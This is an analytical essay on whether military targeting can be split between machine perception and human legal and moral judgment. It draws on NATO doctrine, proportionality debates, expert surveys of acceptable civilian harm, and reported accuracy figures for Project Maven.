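# Dividing military targeting between machine perception and human judgment

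## What is decided at each step between choosing a kind of target and striking one?

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, choose the means, carry out the attack and check the results. Most of it is staff work, in which intelligence analysts study an enemy, officers and lawyers review candidate targets, and a commander approves some of them before an aircrew or missile battery acts. Software has been used in the final stages for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected warships since 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without operator input during the engagement. More recently, armed forces have begun using machine learning in the earlier stages to search drone video, satellite images and telephone data for possible targets.

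One proposal for managing this change is to have machines handle perception while people make the judgments that depend on values and circumstances. Machines detect, track and identify objects from sensor data. People decide which kinds of target a force may attack, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attack is legitimate. In its strongest form, the proposal does not require machines to understand any law. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) argues that no rule obliges a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh harm against advantage. The law concerns the effects of an attack, and people can keep those effects lawful by deciding when, where and against what to use a machine whose limits they know. On this view, a device that can only recognise rocket launchers may still be a lawful tool. It may also be very useful, because software can process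 more imagery than any team of analysts could watch.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025, updated 2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls for new treaty limits on autonomous weapons, which Roorda thinks forces can already use lawfully in many situations. It still divides the work much as Roorda does, allowing machines to carry out technical tasks but requiring people to determine whether an attack is lawful. How clear that division is depends on what people and machines decide at each step, which is easiest to see by following a single target. In an invented case, an army under rocket fire suspects that one of the enemy's mobile launchers is hidden on the edge of a village.

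### The rules that apply to the launcher

The three rules of the law of armed conflict that matter most are all in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires the army to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires the army to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, to give warning if circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be lawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so these duties do not require the army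 to guarantee a result.

To count as a military objective, an object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. An object can contribute by its nature, location, use or purpose. Tanks, warships, military radars and, in this case, the rocket launcher contribute by their nature because they are military in character. A hill can contribute by its location, and a hotel contributes by its use while troops are living there. Purpose means what the enemy intends to do with an object, such as a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Objects that contribute by location, use or purpose are often civilian, and their status can change quickly. If the crew hides the launcher in a farmer's barn, the barn may become a military objective by use, but only for as long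 as they use it. Attacking the launcher itself must also offer a definite military advantage, so a wreck that the enemy has abandoned probably would not qualify.

### Detecting, classifying, identifying and tracking

"Perception" covers several operations that are easily confused. Detection establishes that something is there, such as a warm shape in a cold field. Classification determines what kind of thing it is. Software does this by comparing sensor data with a target profile, a stored set of features (outline, heat or radar signature, speed) that represents a target category such as mobile rocket launchers. Identification, in the strict sense, establishes which individual thing it is, such as the vehicle that fired from the quarry on Tuesday. Tracking follows that vehicle as it moves, so that the vehicle the crew strikes at noon is the one the analyst picked out at eleven.

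Any one of these can fail while the others work. A system may detect a lorry but classify it as a launcher. It may also classify a launcher correctly, lose it behind a row of trees and pick up a lorry on the other side instead.

The terms for these steps are unsettled. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) found that "identify" has at least five meanings in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, from simply detecting something to determining that it is legally a military objective. Much of the later argument over whether machines may make legal assessments comes from this ambiguity.

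### Deliberate targeting

Armed forces use deliberate targeting for targets they know about in advance. Sari works through the 2021 edition of NATO's published doctrine on it. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) adds material from targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

The first decisions concern kinds of target. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, approves broad target sets, and the joint force commander turns the council's aims into military goals and restrictions. At this stage they decide whether the force should attack rocket artillery at all, and under what limits near populated areas. This decision is mainly evaluative, within the bounds of the law, and rests on political aims and general knowledge of the enemy, so it doesn't require a picture of a particular launcher. Ekelhof describes the political guidance as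 often very broad and vague, which presumably leaves much of the evaluation to people further down the chain of command.

In target development, analysts work out what is out there and why it matters. They open a file on the suspected launcher, covering its location, description, function and place in the enemy's rocket force. This work is mainly factual and draws on whatever intelligence the force can collect, but judging how much the enemy depends on one launcher is already partly an evaluation. Ekelhof reports that analysing a whole enemy system may take many months and should preferably begin in peacetime. Other staff then check the file, for example to see whether the images are recent and whether two reports that seem to confirm each other came from the same informant. Sari notes that the Danish military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another.

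Validation is the first mainly legal step. Officers and a legal adviser ask whether the candidate is a military objective and whether attacking it would fit the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. They also consider questions that legal advice alone cannot settle, such as whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive and what would happen if it were left alone. If the file is right, the launcher passes the legal test easily, since it is military by nature. But they have only the file to go on, and Sari points out that validation applies to the target as the intelligence represents it, possibly days or weeks before anyone strikes.

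Planners next match a weapon to the launcher and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of the civilian harm the strike would cause. They take many of the practical precautions at this step. A smaller warhead, a different hour or a different angle of attack may spare the nearest houses. If destroying a supply truck on an empty road would bring a similar military advantage, the law requires planners to choose the truck instead.

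The commander then approves the target, rejects it, or suspends it for lack of intelligence. This step calls for the most value judgment in the cycle, because the commander has to weigh the forecast harm to the village against the value of silencing the launcher, and no instrument measures the two on a common scale. The commander relies almost entirely on the file, the legal advice and the estimate from earlier steps.

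Positive identification comes just before the strike. The aircrew or operator must confirm, by eye or electronically, that the object is the approved target. NATO's definition requires "reasonable certainty" that the entity is a valid military objective, so a crew member who confirms the target is also vouching for a legal conclusion. Sari argues that the duty to verify the target is not complete until this moment, because no one has connected the file with an actual vehicle before then. Afterwards, assessment staff try to establish what the weapon hit and whom it harmed, which can be hard to see from the air, and their findings inform the next round of guidance.

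### Dynamic targeting

If a mobile launcher drives out of the barn before the commander has approved anything, the army turns to dynamic targeting. This covers targets that staff knew about but had not located or selected in time, as well as targets that nobody expected. The usual sequence is find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (NATO's 2021 doctrine adds "exploit" before "assess").

| Step | Question about the launcher | Information | Kind of answer |
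|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Is there something here that could be a launcher? | Drone video, radar, reports from troops | Factual |
| Fix | Where exactly is it, and what is it? | Further sensors pointed at the same place | Factual |
| Track | Is this still the same vehicle? | Continuous observation | Factual |
| Target | May we attack it, with what weapon, and is the expected harm to the village acceptable? | Results of the first three steps, rules of engagement, collateral damage estimate | Legal and evaluative |
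| Engage | Is it still the right vehicle, and do we fire now? | The latest sensor picture | Mainly factual, with a last chance to refuse |
| Assess | What did we hit, and whom did we harm? | Images after the strike, reports from the ground | Factual, then legal |

In the "target" step, whoever holds the authority to engage makes a single decision that combines validation and the commander's approval, often within one small team and in a short time. American doctrine from 2018, which Sari cites, acknowledges that such targets may get less detailed study than deliberate ones. Three factual steps come before this openly legal and evaluative one, and the officer making the decision may have almost no information about the village except what those steps provide.

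### Where machines do this work now

Targeting involves two kinds of system. A decision-support system gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations but applies no force. Under the US Defense Department's 2023 definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. The ICRC uses a similar definition and counts mines as a rudimentary example. Sari excludes mines, arguing that a mine typically reacts to any passer-by without applying criteria to tell one from another. Both exclude a missile that homes in on a specific launcher a person has already chosen, because the missile has nothing left to select.

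Decision-support systems appear at almost every stage. Project Maven, an American programme, detects, classifies and tracks objects in video and satellite images, functions that belong to discovery and development and to the first three dynamic steps. Anduril's Lattice combines data from many sensors into one picture of an area. Israel's Habsora reportedly does something close to validation by cross-checking data before it alerts an analyst, for instance verifying that a flagged telephone is at a certain address. Ekelhof mentions a program, DCiDE, that helps to estimate collateral damage, and forces reportedly also use AI to rank targets. Judging how far to trust a source has been harder to automate, and according to Sari, no existing system runs the whole selection process.

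Autonomous weapons carry out the last steps of targeting, in which they find, fix and engage a target. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area to detect air-defence radars, compares each emission with a library of hostile signatures and dives onto a match. If the radar stops transmitting first, the Harpy breaks off the attack. People choose the target category, the signatures and the required level of certainty before launch. The ICRC reports that forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Defensive guns such as the Phalanx are a special case because a ship's crew has no time for an elaborate targeting process during a missile attack.

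A similar weapon could hunt the launcher near the village. A person would approve a target category (mobile rocket launchers), an area and a time period, then activate the weapon. The weapon would select which vehicle to strike. Any comparison of the harm to that vehicle's surroundings with the value of destroying it would have to rely on a forecast made before activation.

### Human control through the whole process

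Roorda and Ekelhof both answer the common criticism that autonomous weapons take people "out of the loop" by arguing that the targeting process is much longer than the critics suppose.

Roorda describes the steps as leading up to a central decision, after which people can no longer influence the violent effects. For a sniper, this is the decision to pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight, it comes at the last moment when reprogramming is feasible. For a platform that searches an area for tanks, it comes at launch. Whoever makes this decision must be satisfied that the expected effects will be lawful. That requires knowing the present situation, how it may change before the weapon takes effect, how the weapon will behave, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If not satisfied, the decision-maker can narrow the types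 of target, shrink the area, shorten the operation, gather more intelligence or cancel.

Ekelhof argues that militaries select targets largely at an earlier stage, during target development, before anyone has assigned a weapon, and that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. Debating only the weapon therefore leaves out many of the points where people exercise control. New software at those points may either strengthen control, by giving people a better understanding of the situation, or erode it.

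Both accounts seem right about the length of the loop, and they identify many points at which a person can say no, but they are less reassuring about what that person knows. Roorda grants that the real question is how well the decision-maker has assessed the implications. Yet once machines do the perceiving, only the legal and operational requirements among the five things on the list are independent of it. The others are facts that sensors and software help to supply, or facts about how the machine itself will behave. Ekelhof's percentage supports the same concern. If most of targeting is intelligence work, and military AI has arrived first in the intelligence branches, then the human decisions depend increasingly on work done by machines.

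In the village example, suppose the software labels a lorry carrying pipes as a rocket launcher. The legal adviser concludes that the vehicle is a military objective by nature. The commander concludes that damage to two houses is not excessive compared with the value of destroying a launcher. The operator compares the image with the profile and confirms the match. All three may have reasoned well from the information they had, but there is no launcher, so destroying the vehicle brings no military advantage to weigh against the damage to the houses. If the human steps take the machine's outputs as their input, perception and judgment may not be separate tasks.

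## Why would proportionality and legitimacy be left to people?

Even if the software had been right about the village and a rocket launcher did stand at the edge of the fields, someone would still have to decide whether destroying it justified the probable loss of two houses and perhaps the people in them. Writers on military AI give two reasons for leaving that decision to a person. The first is that machines cannot weigh military advantage against civilian lives, or cannot yet do so as well as a competent officer. The second is that, as a matter of principle, a person ought to decide even if a machine would do it equally well. Critics of autonomous weapons often use both arguments together, but better machines would weaken only the first.

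### The argument from capacity

People who argue from capacity hold that a machine may take over a legal assessment only if it performs at least as well as the person it replaces, and that no machine does so for proportionality. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini set the standard at a competent and conscientious soldier, and argue that meeting it would first require solving many deep research problems in AI and robotics. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, claimed that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet legal standards. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) dispute this in *Out of the Loop*.

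Proportionality looks especially hard because its two sides have no common unit. A collateral damage estimate may be three to five deaths, while the military advantage might be a slower enemy advance or a few nights without attacks on the towns within range. Noll (2013), in *Analogy at War*, points out that relating the two presupposes a third element to which both can relate. Additional Protocol I supplies none beyond the word "excessive".

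Part of the commander's task is forecasting, such as estimating how many people are at home at noon or whether the enemy will replace the launcher within a day. Software may well get better at this, and to that extent the argument that machines lack the capacity for these judgments will weaken. But even with a perfect forecast, the commander would still have to weigh three deaths against some nights without attacks. It is not obvious that machines are worse than people at this last step, because people have no fixed way to compare the two either.

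### A formula for proportionality

Some researchers have tried to write the commander's evaluation into software. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, sketch a hypothetical system that would run the whole targeting cycle, legal tests included. For any possible attack, they write IH for the expected incidental harm to civilians and MA for the anticipated military advantage. The attack is lawful if

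IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. To meet the separate duty to minimise harm, the system then prefers the option with the lowest ratio. If two targets offer a similar advantage, it takes the one that endangers civilians less. Their aim is exploratory. They want to show that programmers could express these rules in code, and they make no claim about how to build the parts that would estimate IH and MA, or whether anyone could.

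The threshold p is the most civilian harm allowed per unit of military advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planners expect the strike on the launcher to kill two people and score its advantage at 10. The ratio is 0.2, so with p set at 0.25 the strike is lawful. If another officer scores the same advantage at 7, the ratio rises to about 0.29 and the strike becomes unlawful. The rule for minimising harm also contains a value judgment. An attack that kills six people for an advantage of 40 has a ratio of 0.15, so the system would rank it above the attack that kills two. A commander might agree with that ranking, but whoever wrote the formula has already accepted that extra advantage can justify extra deaths at a constant rate.

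So a program like this would shift the judgment to an earlier time and to the people who choose p and the scoring scheme. This has advantages, since every village would get the same threshold and outsiders could inspect and debate it. But the people who set the threshold wouldn't know anything about this particular village, and they would still need some way of choosing the number.

### Asking experts for the number

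In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist at the Hebrew University, describes the missing number in almost the same terms, as a coefficient that would turn military value into a number of permitted civilian deaths. He and his colleagues had hoped experts would help them find it.

*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports the results of putting the question to 1,483 people: 289 academics who had published on the ethics or law of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about two attacks in an invented war, in which country B has invaded country A without justification. One target is the headquarters of B's general staff, whose loss would badly hamper B's conduct of the war. The other is a fairly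 small air base, one of three that B uses. Both are near densely populated areas, and the chance to strike will probably be gone by tomorrow. A has no way to gain the same advantage with less harm.

Participants first said whether each target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. Those who thought it was could then allow the attack only if no civilians would die, allow it almost regardless of how many would die, name a maximum number of deaths, or say that they had no reasoned answer. Academics and officers chose the first two options less often than the public did. They also tended to permit more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, consistent with the rule that a greater military advantage can justify more civilian harm. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, reports an earlier experiment on targeted killings in which 331 legal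 experts' judgments of proportionality also varied with the relevant facts.

The numbers people named were much less reassuring. The table gives each group's median maximum number of civilian deaths and, in brackets, the range covering the middle half of the answers.

| Group | Enemy headquarters | Small air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
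| American public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

About a quarter of the academics who gave a figure for the headquarters would accept 500 deaths or more, and about a quarter would stop at 50 or fewer. Only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a figure for that target, so the exact boundaries are imprecise, but a larger sample is very unlikely to have eliminated a tenfold gap. Americans in both groups named higher numbers and disagreed more with one another, while combat experience among officers and field of study among academics made no real difference. As a rough test of agreement, the researchers checked whether the range of the middle half of answers was no wider than the median. No national group passed for either target. For the headquarters, the ratio of that range to the median was 1.15 among academics from outside the United States, who came closest to passing, and 5.43 among American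 officers, who were furthest away.

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the research, concludes that civilians may not be able to rely on the rule even when both sides try to follow it. The worry seems reasonable, but the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement is about values. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a jurist who comments on the findings in the 2019 report, suggests that some of it comes from different estimates of the military advantage. In the scenarios, nobody can predict exactly how either attack would affect the war, so two people who put the same value on a civilian life could name very different numbers.

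The disagreement is also about cases in the middle of the range. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan believe experts can still recognise an attack whose harm is plainly excessive, and that the drafters of the treaty may have had only such cases in mind. Amichai Cohen, another commentator in the report, thinks people who look for the right number misread the rule. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He notes that international courts have never convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. In the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the accused had also failed to take all the required precautions.

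For the question of who should decide, I mean whether a person or a program should, the findings cut both ways.

One officer might accept no more than 30 civilian deaths and another as many as 200, so it is hard to define the competent officer whom a machine must match. But this disagreement doesn't show that a machine would do better, because there is no agreed answer to score it against. A program would at least give the same answer every time, but someone would still have to decide whether that answer should be 50 or 500. If expertise can't settle the number, it matters more who is entitled to choose it and who must answer for the choice.

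### The argument from principle

Those questions underlie the argument from principle, which has several versions. *Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, gives a well-known version based on responsibility. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it. If a weapon makes choices that neither its programmers nor its commander could foresee or control, it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming or punishing the machine makes no sense, so nobody is answerable. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the same gap in criminal law, where a conviction usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Everyone from the engineer to the commander could argue that their role was limited and that the machine behaved unpredictably.

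Greater accuracy makes wrongful deaths rarer, but it doesn't close this gap because it doesn't make anyone answerable for the deaths that remain. More predictable weapons might close part of it, since a commander who knows exactly what a weapon will do can hardly deny responsibility for the result. This version of the argument therefore depends on technology more than its supporters sometimes suggest.

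Other writers appeal to dignity. Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer and former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, writes of "death by algorithm". He argues that robots' autonomy is not comparable to the autonomy that lets human beings act as free moral agents. The underlying premise is that we owe anyone whose life is at stake the attention of such an agent, who can grasp what killing means. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, makes a related case in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), comparing the decision to kill with a legal process, in which a person must consider the reasons for and against and be free to decline.

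War already kills many people whom nobody has considered individually, which is a difficulty for the dignity argument. An artillery crew shelling a trench knows nothing about the soldiers in it. Defenders of the argument can reply that a person did at least decide to shell that trench at that moment. But if that is enough, the argument requires fairly little attention to the people killed, and a commander who approves a category of target, an area and a time period might claim to have given as much.

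In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser first argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, so machines could never reproduce it. This is still an argument about machines' capacities, though they expect no engineering to overcome the limit. They then argue that even if a machine made all the choices a good soldier would make, it would not make them for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for reasons in the relevant sense. We do seem to care about this in people, since few would be comfortable sending out a soldier who never broke a rule but killed out of hatred. They conclude only that the machine's decisions would be deficient in one respect, which leaves open whether other considerations could outweigh the deficiency.

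### Is the human in this debate too good to be true?

The strongest argument against leaving these judgments to people is that machines might kill fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made this case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), arguing that a robot feels no fear or anger and has no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot first.

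In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imagined soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and resists negative emotions. He argues that decades of psychological research show no such person exists, least of all in combat. In a reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) proposes that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state can prove that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. He expects weapons to meet this standard sooner in the air and at sea than in dense cities, where they may never meet it. If a weapon does meet the standard, he thinks it is ethically problematic to refuse to use it and accept more civilian deaths.

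Some of Heller's critics doubt that anyone can make the comparison. Bo, who took part in the same exchange, points out that nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors, and that an accuracy rate from one sample may not hold in new circumstances. Heller answers that soldiers' training has the same weakness, and that no army can expose recruits to a realistic fear of death. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that machines have no conception of the value of life. Heller asks why that would lead to more violence, and finds no answer in their article.

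Heller's reply is convincing against anyone who compares real machines with ideal people, but it applies less to proportionality. Most of his examples concern recognition, such as telling a tank from a pickup or seeing that a soldier has raised his hands. He argues that the law generally works with visible, binary distinctions like these, but whether harm is "excessive" isn't such a distinction. Fear and exhaustion also explain the mistakes of a soldier under fire better than those of a commander reading a file at headquarters. His case therefore supports letting machines handle perception more clearly than it supports letting them weigh lives.

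It does make the argument from principle harder to defend, however. Heller calls Sparrow a "soft" deontologist, meaning someone who objects on grounds of duty but would change his mind if machines complied with the law better than soldiers. Better machines wouldn't refute an objection based on duty, but keeping a person in charge would then mean more deaths. Someone who holds the principle absolutely has to accept those deaths, however many there are.

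### Which decisions would people keep?

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to turn these arguments into duties. They want human control to act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, and to ensure that someone is accountable and that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The need for a fail-safe would shrink as machines improved, but the other two needs would remain.

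Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish five levels of human control. At the first, a person selects and attacks targets. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program attacks unless a supervisor vetoes it. At the fifth, the program selects and attacks targets based on goals that people set during planning or activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels the default and let states negotiate exceptions. Approval might be enough for known, mapped targets, and a veto might be enough for defensive guns such as the Phalanx. They rule out the fifth level entirely, which would exclude the weapon that hunts for launchers near the village, even if a commander had chosen the target category, area and hours.

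Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, divides the work by type of decision. He argues that handing important value-based reasoning to machines damages human dignity, so people should decide whenever military necessity and humanity conflict, while machines may gather and combine information. He also thinks human involvement is unnecessary in close-quarters combat, because soldiers there act automatically and by instinct. Heller, however, thinks machines may never match people in close fighting in cities. Dignity might therefore not require a person in a fight where human ability is still needed, so anyone proposing a division of labour has to say whether it is meant to protect dignity or to make use of human ability. The ICRC bases its division on law, holding that people cannot delegate legal determinations to a machine.

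### Legitimacy and the choice of target category

People have to decide more than whether an attack is legal. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind both sides equally, whoever started the war, so an invading army's officer can order a strike that follows all of them even though his country had no right to fight the war. Calling an attack legitimate also implies that it serves a defensible purpose, that it was ordered by someone with the authority to do so, and that it is politically and morally acceptable. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) lists the traditional conditions for starting a just war, which include a just cause, right intent and legitimate authority. He notes that writers on autonomous weapons have given these conditions less attention than the rules for conduct in war.

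A single strike raises similar questions. Destroying the launcher may be lawful but foolish if ceasefire talks open tomorrow or if a shrine stands beside the barn. Kremnitzer argues that commanders fighting terrorist groups should consider the hostility and desire for revenge an attack may create, and the support it may lose at home and abroad. Kwik and colleagues leave political and ethical factors out of their system because states' policies differ, and suggest that each organisation add its own requirements.

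Software could help to predict some of these effects, but authority depends on who makes a decision as well as on what they decide. Even if a program correctly predicted that a government would approve a strike, the government would not yet have approved it. People therefore have a role in legitimacy even if they are no wiser than machines.

People make many of these judgments when they choose a target category. Approving even a technical-sounding category such as "mobile rocket launchers" means deciding that the enemy's rocket fire matters more than, say, its supply lines, and that killing the crews is justified. Setting the category's boundaries also involves values. A commander could approve all launchers, only those that have recently fired, or every vehicle that serves a launcher unit, and each choice would put different people at risk.

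Even categories that seem easy attract some dissent. In the experiment by Statman and colleagues, 97.4 per cent of officers but only 91.1 per cent of academics accepted the invader's headquarters as a legitimate target. For the air base, the figures were 94.9 and 89.3 per cent, before anyone had considered civilian deaths. When a weapon picks out individual launchers by itself, approving the category also replaces the later approvals.

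## Are machines better at perceiving and people better at judging?

A commander who approves "mobile rocket launchers" as a target category relies on a person or machine to recognise one later. Supporters of dividing the work usually expect machines to be better at recognising targets and people to be better at weighing the harm. Both are claims about ability, so researchers can at least try to test them. Engineers have used such comparisons to divide work since 1951, and for much of that time have argued about whether the method is sensible.

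### The Fitts list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of air navigation and traffic control. He and his nine co-authors wanted to know in general which work should go to people and which to machines. Their answer included eleven short comparisons of people and machines, now known as the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list in full.

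According to the list, people were better than the machines of the time at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the method automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to people.

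The proposal for targeting is a shorter list of the same kind, which assigns perception to machines and judgment to people. Fitts and his colleagues assigned both to people. They also warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build later, so moving perception to machines doesn't refute them. But it does mean that each entry holds only for the machines of its time, so someone has to keep checking it.

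Armed forces reason in much the same way. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, traces British and American thinking about "human-machine teaming" to lists like this one. For instance, a 2018 British defence ministry concept note uses what people and machines each do best as the guiding principle for deciding which tasks to automate.

### How well does military software recognise things?

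The American programme Project Maven began in 2017 partly because people could not keep up with the drone video. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the programme, describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

The first version went to the Middle East that December. A week into combat trials, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. This figure is hard to interpret without a human score on the same video. "Accuracy" could also mean either the share of real vehicles that the software found or the share of its labels that were right, and these can be very different.

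People were clearly better at perceiving in a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. The result is more than two years old, and developers have had time to improve the software since. The comparison also has no human score for snow, so some of Maven's drop may reflect pictures that anyone would find difficult.

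According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book, the book also describes models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines. People in Afghanistan had walked across dusty yellow ground, while those in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle. The Afghan figure probably dates from before American forces left in 2021, so it is weak evidence about current software.

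The way the software learns helps explain the size of these drops. Developers show it thousands of labelled pictures (a single algorithm may need 10,000, according to the review), and it picks up whatever features separate the labels. If nearly all the people in the pictures are standing on sand, the software learns little about people among trees. Unfamiliar objects cause the same problem. The algorithms had difficulty identifying Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, which a soldier would recognise at once as tanks, and probably as wrecks.

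Camouflage and decoys are a harder problem, because an enemy can study what the software looks for and change its vehicles accordingly. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, warned that an intelligent adversary could easily trick autonomous systems. The published Maven percentages don't separate hidden vehicles from exposed ones, so they don't show how large this effect is.

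Developers can often improve a poor score. In early 2022 Maven was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Manson says American staff gathered more satellite images, pressed technology companies for better algorithms, and retrained the software overnight on pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, after which it began to find things. She also reports that Maven had spotted people in Afghan drone footage whom human screeners had missed. But retraining requires examples, and there may be very few on the first day in a new place or against a newly disguised vehicle.

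Progress has been slower on drones that must recognise targets by themselves. Manson says automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the American drones she investigated. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms to look for Chinese destroyers, and the algorithms sometimes recognised them. Some of the trouble came from late deliveries, disputes between organisations and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, rather than from the algorithms. A good score on stored images is therefore weak evidence that a complete weapon will perform well.

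Almost all the recent evidence comes from Manson's reporting. This includes the remark by GZERO Media (2026), in its introduction to an interview with her, that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another. Confirmation from published tests would be valuable because the software is already in heavy use. Lawfare's review of her book notes reports that Maven supported American operations against Iran and in Venezuela in the first half of 2026. According to Manson, American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. That figure measures how fast a force can now work, but not how many of the targets the software or people had identified correctly.

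### Accuracy and scale

In line with these results, the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, says that algorithms can identify objects on a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

Software that is worse than analysts at recognising tanks in any given picture can still help them find more by searching more pictures, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 1,000 tanks appear in a week's imagery and that analysts have time to look at a quarter of it. If they recognise 84 per cent of the tanks they see, they find 210. Software that searches all the imagery and recognises 60 per cent finds 600. If the analysts then check only the software's picks, and again recognise 84 per cent of the tanks, they confirm 504, more than twice what they found alone.

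In snow, if the software found 30 per cent of the tanks, the analysts would confirm about 252, barely more than they could find without it. They would never see the 700 tanks the software missed. This rough calculation assumes that analysts do no worse in snow and that they recognise the software's picks at their usual rate, though those are probably the easier tanks. It also leaves out the time analysts would spend checking tractors and lorries that the software wrongly marks as tanks.

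The wrongly marked tractors matter most for the law. Bloomberg's figures of 84 and 60 per cent cover only tanks correctly identified, so they do not measure how often soldiers or software mistook something else for a tank. An army might accept a system that misses many launchers because it finds so many others, but false alarms endanger the people in a village.

The claim that machines are better at perceiving is therefore true for some kinds of performance and false or unproven for others. Boulanin and colleagues reached a similar view in 2020. They found that machines outperformed people at simple recognition only in narrow circumstances, such as sorting an online database of pictures. They also thought machines struggled to recognise intent or context, but they wrote before general-purpose models could describe a scene and suggest an explanation for it.

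The claim that people are better at judging is harder to test. The experts' tenfold disagreement over civilian deaths suggests that judgments of proportionality have no agreed right answer, so researchers can score only the forecasts behind them. Computers can compete with people at forecasting. De Winter and Dodou cite a comparison published in 2000 in which statistical prediction rivalled human experts.

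### Stages and levels

Most real systems share tasks between people and machines, but a two-column list gives each task entirely to one side. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer sets a level of automation for each stage, from a person doing everything to a machine acting without consulting anyone.

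Positive identification of the launcher near the village, just before the strike, might look like this.

| Stage | Work to do | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Get a current view of the vehicle | The operator aims the camera and watches the whole scene | Software chooses the sensor and shows a cropped image |
| Analyse information | Compare the vehicle with the approved target | The operator compares the image with the target file | Software matches the image to a profile and displays "launcher" |
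| Choose an action | Accept or reject the identification | The operator decides without a suggestion | Software accepts any match above a set score |
| Carry it out | Pass the target to the weapon | The operator enters the position | Software sends the position and starts the attack |

The proposal to divide perception from judgment amounts to high automation in the top two rows of the table and low automation in the third. The table also shows that systems in which "a person decides" can give that person very different amounts of information. One operator may accept or reject the identification after watching the whole field for ten minutes, and another after seeing a small square image already labelled "launcher".

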